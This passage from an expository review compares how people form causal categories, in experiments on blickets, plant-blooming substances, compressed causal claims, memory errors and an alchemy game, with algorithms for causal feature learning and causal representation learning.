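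Networks can also resemble each other while differing from people. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler et al., 2025) compared vision models with people on judgments such as which of three pictures is the odd one out. People organize concepts at several levels, from breeds of dog up to broad categories such as animals and vehicles, and the models did not capture all of these levels. Training the models on simulated human judgments brought their answers closer to people's and helped them generalize. The models therefore already had most of the information needed to group concepts as people do, but they needed training on these judgments to produce that grouping.

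Even a perfect similarity score would not establish what a variable means. Zaghw and colleagues explicitly do not assume that the factors that generated a network's activations match the concepts people choose to intervene on. A language model could have a variable that tracks whether a character seems happy, and changing it could make the rest of the story more cheerful. If later chapters often reveal that cheerful characters were miserable all along, predicting the text well requires a separate variable for how they really feel. Without such revelations, the network could drop the distinction, as causal states do.

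## Experiments on how people form causal categories

People also have to build variables out of raw experience, and they do so from infancy. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-old infants a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. After they took the block away, the infants looked longer at two short rods with a gap between them than at one long rod. Infants tend to look longer at what is new, so they had probably taken the two moving ends for a single object. Infants who had seen a stationary rod showed no preference.

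The result fits the rank test of Brady and colleagues, which counts two glued blocks as one object only if they move. But the infants needed only a few minutes of looking, whereas the theorem assumes the learner has seen every possible picture.

Young children group objects by their effects. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel studied this in *Detecting blickets* (2000), using a machine that lit up and played music for some objects but not others. Children aged two, three and four saw an object called a "blicket" set off the machine, saw which other objects also set it off, and then had to say which of the other objects were blickets. In a separate task, they were told which objects were blickets and had to predict what the machine would do. Children often called an object a blicket if it set off the machine, even if it looked different from the first blicket. They were less likely to group objects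 by their association with the lights when the objects coincided with the lights but didn't cause them.

Grouping objects by their effect on the machine gives a causal partition. But the experimenters had already divided the scene into objects, chosen the effect and supplied a word for the category.

### The category that best separates effect from no effect

A cause can be described too broadly or too narrowly. Lien and Cheng (2000), in *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, propose that people choose the description $c$ with the largest contrast for an effect $e$:

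$$\Delta P_c=P(e\mid c)-P(e\mid \text{not } c),$$

with other causes held constant. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 100 smoke one brand of cigarette, 100 smoke another, 100 inhale only steam and 700 inhale nothing. Lung cancer strikes 20 percent of smokers and 1 percent of everyone else. The contrast is 0.19 for "smokes", 0.17 for "smokes the first brand" and 0.13 for "inhales fumes", so "smokes" wins. The rule picks the category and decides whether it is a cause in a single step, but someone still has to choose the effect.

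In their first experiment, 96 students played applicants for a job with a gardener. They saw pictures of substances, each fed to 10 plants, and learned how many of those plants bloomed. For half the students, cool-colored substances usually worked and warm-colored ones did not. For the other half, irregular shapes worked and rotationally symmetrical ones did not. The table shows the average contrast at each level of description.

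| Level of description | Color group | Shape group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One shade, or one variant of a shape | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| One color, or one type of shape | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Warm or cool, or symmetrical or irregular | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Any substance at all | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The researchers deliberately made the best level, the one with the highest contrast, hard to see. Students then sorted sets of three substances by what causes blooming. In the shape group, one set included a new type of irregular shape. 69 percent of students put it with a different irregular shape, and only 25 percent put it with a symmetrical shape of exactly the same color. In the color group, 56 percent put a new warm color with another warm color, while 42 percent matched it by shape. Most students therefore found the best level, but the result for color was fairly weak. Students could make at most two groups,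 so the task could not show whether they would have preferred finer distinctions.

The category students had learned also influenced what they concluded from the same ambiguous evidence. They heard that a friend in a distant country had fed five plants a new substance, which was both warm-colored and irregularly shaped, and that four had bloomed. The friend had no unfed plants, so the cause might have been the country. Among students who had sorted the substance by the intended feature, those in the shape group were confident that it would work in the gardener's yard, while those in the color group were mostly undecided.

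### Old categories persist

Categories learned for one purpose can make a causal relation harder to detect later. Suppose that objects A and C always produce an effect and objects B and D never do. Someone who groups A with C and B with D can predict the effect perfectly from an object's category. But someone who learned earlier to group A with B and C with D will find that each category produces the effect half the time, and may conclude that the categories make no difference.

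In three experiments in *Categories and causality*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2006) showed the same causal evidence to people who had previously learned different categories. These people drew different conclusions about what causes what, and they had a strong tendency to keep their old categories. An earlier paper, *How Categories Shape Causality*, reports that people did this even when better categories were available.

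People can form the old categories without a teacher. In *The tight coupling between category and causal learning* (2010), Waldmann, Meder and colleagues showed people examples of an event that was either part of a causal chain or a common cause of two effects, without telling them which examples belonged together. People formed categories that helped them predict the first causal relation, then tended to reuse these for the second relation, even though other categories would have helped them predict it better.

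Causal feature learning, by contrast, would group A with C whatever the analyst had called them before. Keeping one set of categories isn't necessarily a defect in people, since it saves effort and makes it easier to talk to others, and a category that has been useful for one effect is often useful for the next. But because people do this, a mismatch between an algorithm's variables and a person's may reflect the order in which the person learned things.

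### Learning variables and causes together

Most psychological models of causal learning start with the variables already defined. In 2007 Noah Goodman, Vikash Mansinghka and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a model that learns them along with the causal graph. Each variable corresponds to a region in the space of possible perceptions, and it is true whenever a stimulus falls inside the region. In the gardener's yard, one region might contain all irregular shapes and another only a single type. For data $D$, a set of regions $R$ and a graph $G$, the model applies Bayes' rule:

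$$P(G,R\mid D)\propto P(D\mid G,R)\,P(G,R).$$

Regions score well if the graph built on them makes the data probable, and the prior $P(G,R)$ represents which regions and graphs the learner expected. In the experiment, people learned both the regions and the graph from changing displays, and the model accounted well for their performance.

In 2010, Charles Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum proposed a model that learns kinds of objects by grouping those that share causal powers and typical features. It uses these kinds to learn about new objects faster. For example, suppose half of all blocks set off a machine 90 percent of the time and the rest do so 10 percent of the time. If a new block sets it off on its first try, the probability that the block belongs to the stronger kind rises to 0.9, and the probability that it will work again is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. A learner with no notion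 of kinds, who thought every success rate equally likely, would estimate 0.67. Across four experiments, people learned quickly about new objects, and this model matched their judgments better than the alternatives tested.

These models come closest to causal representation learning, since neither the variables nor the graph is fixed in advance. However, they don't guarantee a unique answer. If two sets of variables explain the data equally well, the choice between them depends on the prior, so two people with different priors can reasonably end up with different variables. A strong prior for familiar categories would also produce the persistence that Waldmann and Hagmayer found.

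### Trading detail for simplicity

In 2024 Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, asked how much detail people want in a causal claim. David Kinney also helped to develop the pragmatic version of causal feature learning. Here the starting point is causal mutual information, which measures how much setting a cause $C$ tells someone about an effect $E$:

$$\mathrm{CMI}(C,E)=\sum_{c,e}q(c)\,P(e\mid do(c))\log_2\frac{P(e\mid do(c))}{P(e)},$$

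where $q(c)$ is the probability of each intervention. The cost of replacing $C$ with a coarser variable $\hat C$ is the information lost, $\mathrm{CMI}(C,E)-\mathrm{CMI}(\hat C,E)$. The causal information bottleneck of Simoes and colleagues makes a very similar trade.

Participants read about experiments on invented mushrooms, rocks or insects. In the insect version, larvae grew up in tanks that were warm or cold and humid or dry, and some developed blue wings, though only 1 percent did in cold tanks. People rated how good it would be to include various statements in a summary, such as "raising larvae in a warm tank causes blue wings" or the same claim about a "warm, humid tank". The last column shows how many people rated the broad claim higher than the detailed one.

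| Study | Blue wings, warm and humid | Blue wings, warm and dry | Bits lost by the broad claim | Preferred the broad claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (450 people) | 70% | 70% | 0 | 36% |
| 1 | 85% | 70% | 0.01 | 21% |
| 1 | 98% | 70% | 0.06 | 10% |
| 2 (483 people) | 55% | 55% | 0 | 39% |
| 2 | 85% | 55% | 0.04 | 10% |
| 2 | 98% | 55% | 0.11 | 2% |

On average, people rated the broad claim higher than the detailed one when it lost no information, about the same when it lost 0.01 bits, and lower when it lost 0.04 bits or more. The preference for simplicity was mild, since most people did not rate the broad claim strictly higher even when humidity made no difference.

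These results count against a simple rule that people prefer the claim with the highest contrast. When the rates are 98 and 70 percent, "warm" has a contrast of 0.83 and "warm and humid" has 0.74, yet people preferred the more detailed claim. A third study, of 458 people, tested the rule more strictly. It divided temperature into four ranges and labeled the outer two extreme. In one condition, both moderate ranges gave blue wings 70 percent of the time and both extremes gave them 43 percent of the time. In another, the moderate ranges gave them 70 and 98 percent of the time and the extremes 1 percent. In both conditions, the contrast of the broad claim, "moderate temperature", was 0.09 higher than that of the narrower claim. People preferred the broad claim in the first condition, where it lost no information, but preferred the narrower claim in the second, where the broad one lost information.

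Kinney and Lombrozo then argue that lost information matters only if it could change a decision. For example, a pharmacy might be choosing which headache medicines to stock. Type-1 Reptol helps 90 percent of patients, Type-2 Reptol helps 70 percent, and another ingredient helps almost nobody. If the pharmacy stocks anything that helps at least half of patients, it stocks both types, and knowing that "Reptol relieves headaches" is enough. If it requires 80 percent, it stocks only Type-1, so the type matters. Three further experiments, on how people rate, produce and represent causal claims, had results consistent with this argument.

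Accurate prediction is one of many goals that fit the same scheme. Kinney and Lombrozo show that when an agent is rewarded only for assigning the right probabilities to the effect, the value of the lost information equals the number of bits lost.

### What people fail to remember

In *Constructing causal stories*, Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that rating a ready-made sentence is different from forming a category from experience, so they look for categories in people's mistakes instead. In their first experiment, 482 adults predicted whether a block would set off a blicket detector. The blocks were black or white, and cubes or cylinders. For most participants, only one feature mattered, such as shape. After the last trial, the researchers unexpectedly asked participants which block they had just seen.

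After 16 trials, only 45 percent answered correctly. Another 30 percent chose the block with the right relevant feature but the wrong irrelevant one, such as a white cube instead of a black cube. People who saw only two trials, too few to learn the rule, remembered the block better. The researchers acknowledge that people may have confused the last trial with earlier ones that followed the same rule. The excess of rule-consistent errors was statistically significant in only one of the two 16-trial conditions.

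The second experiment is more convincing. People watched a cube slide down a ramp and stop at one of four positions, and had to predict whether it would cross a finish line between positions 2 and 3. The cube's color was enough to predict this, while the ramp's color affected only the exact position. When the researchers later asked for the exact position, people usually got the side of the line right but often confused 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Someone who remembered only the side would choose the right position half the time. People were right 52 percent of the time for the outer positions and 64 percent for the inner ones, so they had kept only a little extra detail.

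The researchers then moved the line to between positions 3 and 4. People who saw the same slides with the new line were more likely to mistake position 2 for position 3 than for position 1. So the grouping depended on the question people had been asked, much as a causal partition depends on the chosen effect.

In a third experiment, 239 people saw only pictures from before and after each slide. For half of them, the ramp faced backward, yet the cube ended up beyond the ramp's high side. When the ramp was later turned around, 45 of these 119 people answered as if the ramp threw the cube, 27 as if something always pushed the cube toward the finish line, and 7 as if the cube slid downhill. The other 40 people's answers fit none of these patterns.

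The training pictures fit both a throwing ramp and an outside push, so people who had seen the same evidence inferred different latent variables and made opposite predictions once the ramp changed direction. People, like algorithms, can disagree when the data fit several answers. However, the researchers supplied the three candidate explanations in their model and leave open how people think of such explanations.

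### Choosing how closely to look

Most of these participants only watched or read. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, 70 people could also act, in an alchemy game with flasks that differed in temperature, color and weight. At each step, a player set one property of one flask and chose whether to see the consequences on a coarse, medium or fine scale. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. Players then had to bring particular properties to target values.

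People chose the medium scale 43 percent of the time, the fine scale 38 percent and the coarse scale 19 percent. From the first task to the last, use of the medium scale rose from 35 to 46 percent, while use of the coarse scale fell from 25 to 17 percent and the fine scale from 40 to 37 percent. The shift therefore came mainly from people using the coarse scale less. People who used the medium scale more also reached more goals, but the correlation was only 0.24, and a person's own changes in scale were not reliably linked to their success.

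The researchers scored each choice by several criteria that a machine could use. Representational empowerment, which measures how far changes to a learner's model could change the goals it can reach, best predicted which scale people chose. Information gain, a standard measure of reduced uncertainty, did worse. The best predictor of which flask people would act on was a measure of how many future states of the world they could bring about. This is the closest existing comparison between human choices of variables and the rules an algorithm might follow. But people chose from three given scales, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would invent a variable.

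### People beside algorithms

No published experiment appears to have given people and a variable-discovery algorithm the same raw data and then compared the categories they formed. Shin and colleagues describe most work on causal abstraction, including Chalupka's, as theoretical and not directly connected with how people think. In Chalupka's digit experiment, people supplied the effect that the algorithm had to explain, not categories to compare with the algorithm's. The Muttenthaler study compared vision models with people on how they group things by similarity, which is different from grouping them by cause or effect.

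Existing studies that compare people with machines start with the variables already chosen. Bahr and Maldonado (2025), in *Cause-effect perception in an object place task*, had people place objects in virtual reality with touch feedback, and ran three standard causal discovery algorithms on the same kind of task. Most people could tell which variables were related but were unsure which was the cause, whereas algorithms such as PC could identify the direction. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) compared AI models with 80 people on puzzles that each had three solutions. People needed about 7.4 attempts to find the first solution and 3.7 to find the second. They did equally well whether the puzzle involved a common cause or a common effect, while GPT and Gemini models favored one structure and Claude the other. Neither study shows whether people and machines would have picked the same variables.

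Any broader comparison between people and these methods has to be indirect. People most resemble causal feature learning and its pragmatic version in how their categories depend on the effect and the goal. Moving a finish line or changing a stocking rule changes which distinctions people keep. As with those methods, categories learned for one task can be poorly suited to another. After learning to predict which side of the line a cube would reach, people struggled to say where it would stop. Causal states and the renormalization group aim at summaries that serve many purposes, but these experiments give no evidence that people form such categories when they have a single task.

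There is much less evidence on how people use their own actions to form causal categories. The theorems on latent variables need interventions that together reach every variable, and they usually take the datasets as given. People choose what to try next, and in the alchemy game their choices followed the goals they were given. But acting doesn't guarantee the right causal conclusion, as the uncertain participants in virtual reality showed.

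People differ most sharply from causal discovery algorithms in inheriting words and categories. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) applies causal discovery to measurements from vehicles, robots and questionnaires, and describes the resulting graph as having "no semantics attached". The paper presents this as an advantage because the graph is free of the biases of existing knowledge. A person who hears the word "blicket" gets a category before seeing any evidence for it. In *Detecting blickets*, the name alone was a clue to what an object would do.

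People also tolerate small differences that an exact causal partition would not. A difference between 85 and 70 percent puts humid and dry tanks in separate causal classes, but at that level people on average rated the broad and detailed claims about equally. They read the exact percentages, so noisy data did not cause this tolerance. The causal information bottleneck could reproduce it with a suitable weight on simplicity, but the tolerance would have to vary with the decision at hand, which a single fixed weight does not allow.

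Even when people use the same variables as a structural causal model, they may not reason as the model requires. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reviews studies of the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, once a variable's direct causes are known, only its own effects can provide further information about it. For example, a barometer reading doesn't help predict a storm once the air pressure is known. People often grasp this in simple cases but reliably violate it when the relations are more random and they have to learn the structure from a description. According to the review, experimenters typically provide the causal structure in a cover story, which is one reason there is so little evidence on how people choose variables for themselves.

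### Categories that carry value

The level of detail in someone's causal claims can reveal what they value. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, consider the claim that living in a neighborhood with many families with children increases purchases of bicycles. A speaker who instead says "an affluent neighborhood with many families" suggests that affluence matters to how they think and make decisions about society. According to Shin and colleagues, people in the experiments were able to draw such inferences. An algorithm might use the same clue, at least to learn which distinctions a person wants to keep for a given effect.

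The categories people use to predict an effect may not be the ones they care about. For example, a parent may sort foods by whether they make a child ill but care far more about whether the child enjoys dinner.

The participants who forgot a block's color were earning a bonus for predicting a machine's behavior. If the white cube had belonged to someone's late mother, they would have remembered that it was white, even though its color would still not have affected the machine.
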